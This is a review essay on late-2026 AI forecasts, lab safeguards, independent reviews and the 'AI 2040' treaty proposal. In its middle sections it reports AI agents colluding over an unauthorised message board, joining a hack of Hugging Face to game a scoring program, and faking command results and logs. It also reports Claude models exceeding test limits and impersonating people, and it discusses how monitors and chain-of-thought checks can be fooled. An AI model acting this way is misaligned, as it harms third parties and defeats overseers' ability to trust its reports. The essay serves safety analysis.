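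METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it contributed a speedup of between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, which would speed up overall progress about 1.45 times if algorithms account for half of it. Events could therefore be well ahead of the scenario or still behind it.

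Anthropic's own figures also suggested fast automation. By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that the company adopted, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thought this didn't show that AI would soon do research without people. In cases where Anthropic's researchers believed they had chosen the wrong direction, the company found that Claude would have suggested a better one 64% of the time, compared with 20% where they thought they had chosen well. Anthropic had grown from tens of employees to thousands without a radical change in its rate of progress, so adding many automated researchers might help less than it seems.

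Wiblin's other doubt was about messy work, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, had put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Research has messy parts too, and nobody had measured whether AI was improving at them as fast as at coding. *TasteVal* has since found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which weakens the doubt about research judgement but not the one about messy work.

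### The range of forecasts

Forecasts still differ widely, partly because people are predicting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Ryan Greenblatt had given powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

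In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of work was 2040. Erdil expected that in 2027, AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots would be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

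Larger panels are more cautious still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047. The milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the survey took place in April and May, months before METR's estimate. Both groups had already raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

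### Was 2027 a reasonable date to plan for?

It was reasonable to plan for 2027, although the forecast could still turn out wrong. Hobbhahn asked readers only to give a 2027 timeline more than a 10% chance. *AI 2027* gives it a much higher chance, and even Erdil, a leading sceptic, is close to the threshold. His 20% estimate covers both 2027 and 2028, so his figure for 2027 alone may be 10% or less. But the estimate is also for something harder than replacing a top researcher. Patel reported that Erdil and Kokotajlo did not consider their disagreement very large, and that both thought the situation called for a plan.

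Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts would have been a poor guide to when to prepare. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's shifted later by more than two years and Lifland's by about four. Ten months after that, both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company that responded to the longer forecasts by putting off slow work, such as rebuilding its data centre security, would have lost most of a year.

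## 2026: Which planned safeguards were in place

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were monitoring their own agents, publishing long reports on the risks of their models and letting outsiders check some of the evidence, all of which Hobbhahn had asked for. He had also asked for SL4 security, monitors that could catch a scheming model, and leaders who would agree in advance on what evidence should make them pause. Companies had made much less progress on these, and Anthropic had moved backwards on pausing.

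### Security

Hobbhahn wanted security at SL4 on RAND's scale in place before AI could replace a top researcher. Anthropic's public aim in 2025 was lower, closest to SL3. The security measures it introduced that May with Claude Opus 4 were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the barriers against a misaligned model, along with sandboxes (closed environments where a model can run code) and reviews of code changes. But a barrier that can contain a model would not necessarily stop a foreign intelligence service, which can also recruit employees or attack suppliers.

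Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, a workplace chat system, through flaws in third-party software. OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. Chat systems don't normally hold model weights, so the breach doesn't show that anyone could have copied a model. It matters more for the research secrets that Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect immediately, because researchers discuss their ideas in chat. State-backed hackers also attack suppliers, and a company at SL4 would have to withstand such attacks.

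### The July 2026 break-in

Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were among roughly 1,200 agents, run by OpenAI in separate sandboxes, that had started using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, published a summary under the same title.

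The agents' most common written reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the program would reject answers if it detected cheating. The test itself made cheating more likely because many of its target programs, 30% to 40% by METR's estimate, were impossible to break into in the intended way.

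Hundreds of agents used the attack to take data from Hugging Face and look for deeper access. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure, and continued to do so after 13 July. OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Its sandboxes had therefore failed to keep agents apart for about two months before the attack, and OpenAI either did not notice the communication or did not stop it.

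The agents also tried to falsify records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, although Greenblatt reported that all the fakes the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. Agents altered some logs but, as far as the investigators could see, not the original transcripts. Unlike Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a log falsified to fool a scoring program will also mislead any person who reads it.

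One of Hobbhahn's readers had feared that a company in a race would keep using a model it had caught misbehaving. After the incident, however, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it. This also prevented the investigators from running the model under different conditions to find out what had caused its behaviour.

In its own report, OpenAI promised better training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought these were good steps but saw little self-reflection about the company's decision-making or safety culture. Hobbhahn had considered culture the part of his plan that no company could complete by 2027.

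For the outside investigation, Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes. They therefore could not establish why containment had failed, which is what another company would most need to know.

They also had too much material to read themselves. METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which cost around $400,000 at public prices and was covered by OpenAI. It relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to check, and that analyst suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR found no evidence that either had downplayed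 the behaviour on purpose, but the case shows how a biased monitor could mislead people without lying outright.

### Other escapes

The July attack was the largest of several incidents. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Moody (2026) recounted in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that agents in the most serious runs created fake human identities to manipulate people.

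Claude models also broke into real systems in four earlier tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a setup mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. A model that believes its target is simulated may just be doing the task it was given, so these four cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the July attack.

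Anthropic at first went further, telling Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration ...". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the company later retreated from this claim. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it carried on if it noticed signs that its targets were real.

Disclosure could also be slow. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to work together on tasks, sometimes impersonating one of its administrators. Moody wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before the public did. He also objected to calling such agents "rogue", arguing that it makes them sound like people and obscures the practical issues.

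METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and the training that produced them. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

The July investigators could say why agents joined the attack because the agents had written their reasons in their chain of thought, which OpenAI shared in raw form along with the transcripts. This reasoning was still legible enough to use, at least for the models in that incident. In *AI 2027*, the leading company gives up readable reasoning in March 2027.

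The same transcripts are some evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Agents wrote openly about cheating and tampering, which a model trying to hide its motives would have avoided. However, a transcript doesn't show what the model left out. Hobbhahn had wanted hundreds of tests to settle whether the reasoning was faithful.

*Have we already lost?* gave a similar assessment in April. It described the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and plausibly of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, as still relatively honest and useful for monitoring. OpenAI seemed to be making a serious effort to keep it that way, but the paper warned that this might be fragile. Hobbhahn asked for more, since he wanted companies to keep reasoning readable even if that made models much more expensive to run. The extra expense would be hard to justify to customers and investors once a cheaper method existed.

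Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful while leaving it readable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to a section on exposing models' reasoning to "grading pressure", which Mowshowitz thought had happened "quite a lot". If the program that grades a model's work also sees its reasoning, the model can earn a better grade by writing reasoning that looks good, so it is less reassuring when a monitor later finds nothing suspicious.

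After the July incident, some readers wondered whether monitoring a model's reasoning would still make sense in a year. One researcher thought it would, although some of the reasoning in the investigation was becoming harder to read, and suggested a separate stage of training that rewards only readability. The usual danger comes from rewarding a model for finishing a task while punishing it for writing about cheating, because the model then does best by cheating without writing about it. The separate stage would not create that incentive. The argument is plausible but needs testing, because a model could learn to write clear reasons that are not its real ones.

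### How much companies could monitor

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows that monitoring had reached a large scale but could still easily miss something. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing files for METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in a group of transcripts that the search had missed.

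Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious. A search on this scale needs AI because no human team could read so many transcripts. But the search came about seven months after the January break-in, too late to prevent any harm.

Much of the monitoring that Anthropic describes in its August report also happens after the agents have acted. AI systems summarise agents' work in several layers before an alert reaches an employee. This reduces the large number of false alarms that Hobbhahn's monitoring would involve, but it makes the employee dependent on the summaries. In July the worrying pattern was cooperation among many agents, and some of their transcripts might have looked harmless on their own. Hobbhahn had asked for monitors that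 compare conversations to catch such patterns.

Monitoring coverage also had gaps. Mowshowitz noted that the August report disclosed unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed to an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk because of it.

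### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

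METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than that version suggested.

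If METR was right, Anthropic's models were safe enough in July largely because they still lacked capabilities the company was trying to give them. That is a poor basis for a 2027 plan, because this reason for confidence disappears as models improve. The plans needed safeguards that would still work when AI could replace a top researcher.

The field had no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. One difficulty is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem METR (2026) had raised in March in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Companies also train on problems similar to those they test for. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody could easily tell whether training had made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra had helped investigate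 the July attack for METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on research automation in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had drawn too strong a conclusion from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was more convinced by its own tests and by the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

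By November that reassurance was weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had changed since its previous risk report. An early warning is useful only if someone recognises it at the time, and METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July.

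### Who checks the companies

METR's access improved during the autumn. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR saw extensive private data and could tell readers whenever Anthropic removed something.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This concern is reasonable, and Aschenbrenner would probably have approved of the redactions. But protecting research secrets makes it harder for the public to check a company's safety claims, so outsiders have to trust the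 few people who saw the evidence.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR had too few staff, some had close social ties to people at AI companies, and it worked from Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, which also hosted some of those companies' employees. Anthropic could also withdraw METR's access at any time.

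METR's published criticism is some evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's main safety argument far from adequate. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked the findings, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. METR also had no power to make Anthropic act on its reviews.

Other companies had also allowed outside assessments, though less often than Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

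### The promise to pause

In 2024 many safety researchers relied on companies to slow down if their models became dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of its responsible scaling policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if it could not provide enough assurance that the risk was under control.

Anthropic also created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprinted, that this framework had no binding rules on models used only inside the company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's promise to British officials also doesn't cover internal models.

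Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. To explain why Anthropic wanted that flexibility, Amodei argued that the company improves safety across the industry by showing that a successful company can be careful, and that it has much more influence at the frontier. Amodei argued that a company that paused alone would lose that influence while its rivals carried on. Amodei also listed costly decisions from the past year, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to Claude Mythos and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

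These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But the old promise was about stopping development of the next model, not holding back a finished one. It was valuable because employees and rivals knew in advance when the company would have to stop. Without it, they have to rely on the judgement of leaders who believe that staying at the frontier is itself good for safety, and who can therefore nearly always find a reason to continue.

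Companies could still slow down without having promised to. Cotra noted that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Someone purely cynical about the companies would have expected less. But the slowdown came after the harm, whereas Hobbhahn wanted leaders to look for the evidence beforehand.

A company's lead limits how long it can slow down alone. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argued that Anthropic was in practice racing to the most capable AI it could control, and would then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month, much shorter than the delay even Hobbhahn's imaginary company would have accepted. This estimate is one outsider's judgement, but the short gaps between leading models in 2026 make it believable.

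### What the 2024 strategy got wrong and right

In *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), the person who reconstructed the unwritten plan of 2024 reviewed its results. Parts 2 and 3 conclude that we have not, but the author had become more pessimistic.

Company promises had been disappointing. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks had always been looser than Anthropic's, and many companies' frameworks did not mention withdrawing a model. The author thought xAI had plausibly already broken its own framework. Ambitious research programmes to explain how models work, or to produce strong guarantees about them, had not had major success. AI progress had been fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility. The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need.

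The author also worried that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent and that the safety community hardly existed outside it, so few people could correct the company if it was wrong about an important question. One commenter called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations were independent. Another agreed about technical work, but not about governance, forecasting or public opinion. Researchers without access to the largest models cannot easily study behaviour that small models don't show. A third commenter said that working near a leading company increases a person's effect on the world but does not guarantee that the effect is good.

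Part 3 of *Have we already lost?* gave reasons for hope. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so plans that relied on a careful company leading the field looked more realistic. Government safety institutes had survived, and the American public remained suspicious of AI, though mostly because of concerns about jobs and electricity. The improvised methods for aligning and controlling models had kept working longer than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, and *Have we already lost?* reported no observed cases of them deliberately trying to sabotage a company's internal processes.

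One commenter doubted that the absence of serious scheming in April 2026 was good news, since *AI 2027* has it appear only in later, more capable models. If weaker models had schemed sooner, Anthropic could have published the evidence and made a stronger case for slowing down. Other readers questioned the political hopes. One feared that public anger about AI would produce laws that did little about extinction risk. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, and could think only of the Netherlands withholding chipmaking machines.

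The commenter's doubt looked justified three months later, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the company's scoring program and logs. They were trying to raise their test score, so this was not the long-term sabotage that safety researchers fear most. But a plan could no longer assume that current models would leave a company's internal systems alone. The author also predicted that people would respond better to real incidents than to abstract arguments. That held up well, since companies slowed some of their training only after that summer's incidents.

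By December 2026, the measures in the plans stood as follows:

| Measure | Who asked for it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 security or better | Hobbhahn; Aschenbrenner wanted protection against the most determined states | Unproven; Anthropic's stated aim in 2025 was close to SL3, and testers later entered its Slack |
| Containment of untrusted models | Aschenbrenner, Shah and colleagues | Failed at OpenAI in July; Claude models also reached real systems during tests |
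| Legible reasoning | Hobbhahn; the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* | Still readable enough to explain the July attack, with signs of decline |
| Faithful reasoning | Hobbhahn | Some indirect evidence; grading pressure at Anthropic weakens it |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Hobbhahn, Shah and colleagues | Very large in scale, but often after the fact and with gaps in coverage |
| Independent review | Bowman, Hobbhahn | More frequent and better informed, but companies control access |
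| Advance commitments to pause | The 2024 strategy, Hobbhahn | Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February |
| A lead to spend on safety | Aschenbrenner, Clymer | Possibly less than a month at Anthropic |

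## July to December 2026: Proposals to slow down

A company that leads its rivals by less than a month cannot gain much time for safety work by slowing down on its own. In July 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed that governments create that time together. Its new scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", differs from the earlier one in showing what the group thinks should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. It arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

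The group recommends the deal but presents most of what follows from it as a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the new text, described a premise in which the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

The group set the deal in 2029 for the sake of the story but wanted one sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo gave even odds that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If they do, a deal in 2029 would come after the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent.

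The scenario also sketches four alternatives. Plans B, C and D resemble those in Greenblatt's 2025 list, except that in Plan B the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage. In Plan S, governments ban new models and let people keep using existing ones. Negotiations fail in the stories for B, C and D because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance.

### A deal without trust

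The United States and China start the negotiations. Over a year or two they bring in other countries with significant AI programmes or important roles in the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this "Consortium" would let each country regulate its own companies and see what the others allowed, rather than act as a global regulator. He compared the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

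Both sides first have to account for their chips, using much the same methods as MIRI's draft treaty. According to Alexander, the group estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Each side would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other side's inspectors could visit.

Kokotajlo said that the two countries could begin at once by switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm it, as *AI 2027* had described. To avoid the expense of idle chips, the plan uses devices that let existing data centres serve customers but not do large training runs, while companies build new, monitored data centres for training. He estimated that a crash programme would take six to 18 months. The first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

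The other 1.5% of chips might go to a secret project. The group considered a case in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Additional research for Plan A* says that this estimate is very uncertain and that team members had different intuitions about it.

Kokotajlo's more general answer to people who fear secret projects was that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in months with their giant data centres, so the present race would be even more dangerous than he thought. This is a good argument against continuing to race, but it doesn't make the deal safer, because the deal would also fail if AI progress turned out to need few chips.

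### Public research

The most unusual part of the plan is "total research transparency". Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity in real time, so anyone could see how companies designed, trained and aligned their models. Conversations with customers would stay private, and companies would not have to publish model weights.

Kokotajlo expected this to speed up safety research and make it harder for a company or president to give AI systems secret loyalties. For example, if researchers found that Claude favoured Anthropic, outsiders could examine its training and judge whether the company had intended this. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He replied that monthly audits give a company a month between visits to break the rules, and that an auditor may not recognise dangerous work that looks like alignment research. If the logs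 are public, rival companies have a reason to search them for problems.

Publication would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government would control the only powerful AI. The United States would keep its lead in computing power but give up its lead in algorithms. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had wanted research secrets kept under military-style protection. Kokotajlo thought China was probably stealing most of these secrets already, which would make the concession small, but if he is wrong, it may be the largest in the deal.

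A reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan warned that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then no longer help. The reader wanted to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, much as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons.

*AI 2040*'s authors answered that the plan does slow down research on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve once the United States and China both had such an algorithm, since each could run it without the other knowing. The reader conceded that extinction would probably still follow and that secrecy would mainly delay it. A comment on another copy of the plan added that nobody can take back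 published research, which is hard to answer because the plan is supposed to make progress reversible.

### How fast AI may improve

After a pause of about six months in 2029 to set up the inspections, the two governments cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession.

Kokotajlo believed that people could control AI of this level even if it was misaligned. Models from several companies would monitor each other, while other AI systems tried to get past them to find weaknesses in the monitoring. Meanwhile, researchers would improve training until the models were honest in practice, though not provably so in every situation. Huge numbers of these models would then work on alignment methods for superintelligence. If they failed, the pause could continue.

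Kokotajlo thought three months, the longest delay Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept, was obviously too short to solve alignment. He said even a decade would probably be too short for people working without AI, so the plan still relies on automated alignment research but gives it years instead of months.

For most people, life would still change quickly during this slowdown. In the story the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, because chips and robots multiply much faster than human workers can. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits for them. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend. Kokotajlo expected this period to be "very bewildering and scary".

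Alexander gave three reasons not to go more slowly. Arms agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A secret project would eventually succeed. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a university could train a dangerous model, and inspectors can't watch every university. Under the plan, once alignment is solved, in about 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. People might be unable to reverse that step, although the plan was designed to be reversible.

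### The ability to destroy each other's chips

The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so a broken deal could leave it in more danger than no deal. Suppose companies were a year away from superintelligence when the deal began. With four more years of chips, they might need only a month. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal, by either of two methods:

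- The chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country.
- Each country builds its new data centres near its rival, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them.

In the second case, Kokotajlo expected the staff to destroy the chips before the rival's troops could take them. This would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected the threat of sabotage to restrain the race without a treaty, whereas this proposal makes the threat part of an agreement.

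Tom Davidson, another researcher, objected that the threat might not be believable, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return. In his conversation with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo accepted that if a new American president decided to build superintelligence and the safety case looked fairly good, other countries might be too afraid of the economic damage to act. The problem also grows with time. Once 92% of Americans had no job and lived partly on income from chips, destroying the chips would be ruinous, and by then there would be enough chips for a very fast intelligence explosion.

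Davidson suggested limiting new data centres and letting algorithms improve instead. If that deal broke down, countries would need years to build more chips. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but preferred his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because plentiful chips would make it practical to use safe but inefficient methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable even if that takes ten times the computing power.

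### The authors' own odds

Kokotajlo, speaking from memory, told 80,000 Hours that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at roughly 5% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the authors' individual estimates as 3% to 15%. The difference may come from how closely a deal has to resemble Plan A to count.

Friedman also cites the authors' estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Combined with Kokotajlo's range, this gives a chance of about 3% to 10% that governments adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of collapse or serious weakening would reach 73% over 20 years. This is the best argument for a ten-year delay rather than the multi-decade halt that MIRI wants.

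Kokotajlo recalled an estimate of about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the deal in place, and compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still preferred the plan because he thought AI systems were more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions. His greatest worry about it was that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the first years.

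### Would governments agree?

Friedman mainly objected that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. A reader of the announcement made a similar point, and asked why the American government would leave such dangerous technology with private companies. The Defense Production Act might let the government take over the companies, and a candidate who promised to do so could appeal to voters more than rivals with more complicated proposals.

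Kokotajlo responded to such doubts by saying that he was recommending the deal, not predicting it, and that political limits can shift quickly. The Trump administration had opposed nearly all AI regulation, then issued an order restricting exports of Claude and stopping its deployment because people might get around its safeguards. This shows that a government can act fast against one company, but it is weaker evidence that two rival governments can agree to inspect each other.

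His group had also run about 100 war games. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after an AI had escaped. About ten games assumed from the start that both countries already wanted something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though some still failed. In about two games, governments limited computing power without looking at how companies used it, made little progress on alignment, and then lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the limits. War games can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but the players' choices don't show how likely real leaders are to agree.

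China might not want a deal either. Kokotajlo thought that its leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously and that they believed their position would improve with time. They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or realised that they could not catch up with American computing power. Even then, chip smuggling could ruin the negotiations, because the Chinese government could not prove that it had no secret project if it did not know where all the chips in China were.

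*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism. It supports making AI research more open but finds that the agreement has no procedures for making decisions, so governments could see each other's research without having agreed on what to forbid. Kokotajlo expected them to argue case by case. If a Chinese company developed AI that learned continuously on the job, which might break existing alignment methods, and Chinese regulators allowed it, the United States could complain, impose tariffs or, in the worst case, destroy the chips. He hoped a more formal process would develop later. This may be realistic, but it would leave the fewest rules in the first years, when he most fears mistakes by regulators.

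Some critics wanted to stop AI development altogether. A reader of Mowshowitz's review, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubted that the world could have millions of expert-level AI systems for years without one of them leading to superintelligence. Kokotajlo said that MIRI's researchers expected a failure even earlier, before anyone had built trustworthy AI experts. In the online discussion, Plan A's authors conceded that Plan S, a complete halt, "might even be better than Plan A". They preferred Plan A mainly because they did not expect a complete halt to last.

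### Starting with one country

The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race with China does. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind and wished the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to do the same. He thought China would take the offer more seriously if the United States had already slowed its own companies, and that the benefits would begin before the negotiations ended.

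He tentatively suggested a limit on research budgets. Leading companies used perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. A rule could reduce this share to 20% and leave 80% for customers, which would cut research computing by 60%. He guessed that AI progress would slow by 25% to 50%. He thought China would catch up only a little, because much of its progress came from copying American work. The government could check compliance without much expertise, and customers might pay less.

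The boundary between the two uses would need to be defined carefully, however. Companies also run finished models to produce training data and do research, which can look much like serving customers in a data centre's records. As AI takes over more of the research, a company would gain more by disguising this work as customer use.

In early August the group followed up with tentative proposals for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which defined "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or internationally. The paper responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management,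 District of Columbia, and Census, as AI Futures Project announced.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that government and industry develop those tools by building prototypes and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile work on monitoring other countries' chips without those countries' cooperation. IFP also wanted to extend the American lead to gain more time, whereas Plan A would let other countries catch up.

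### OpenAI, Anthropic and Congress

OpenAI had already argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough.

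OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. It would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be bad for safety, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating.

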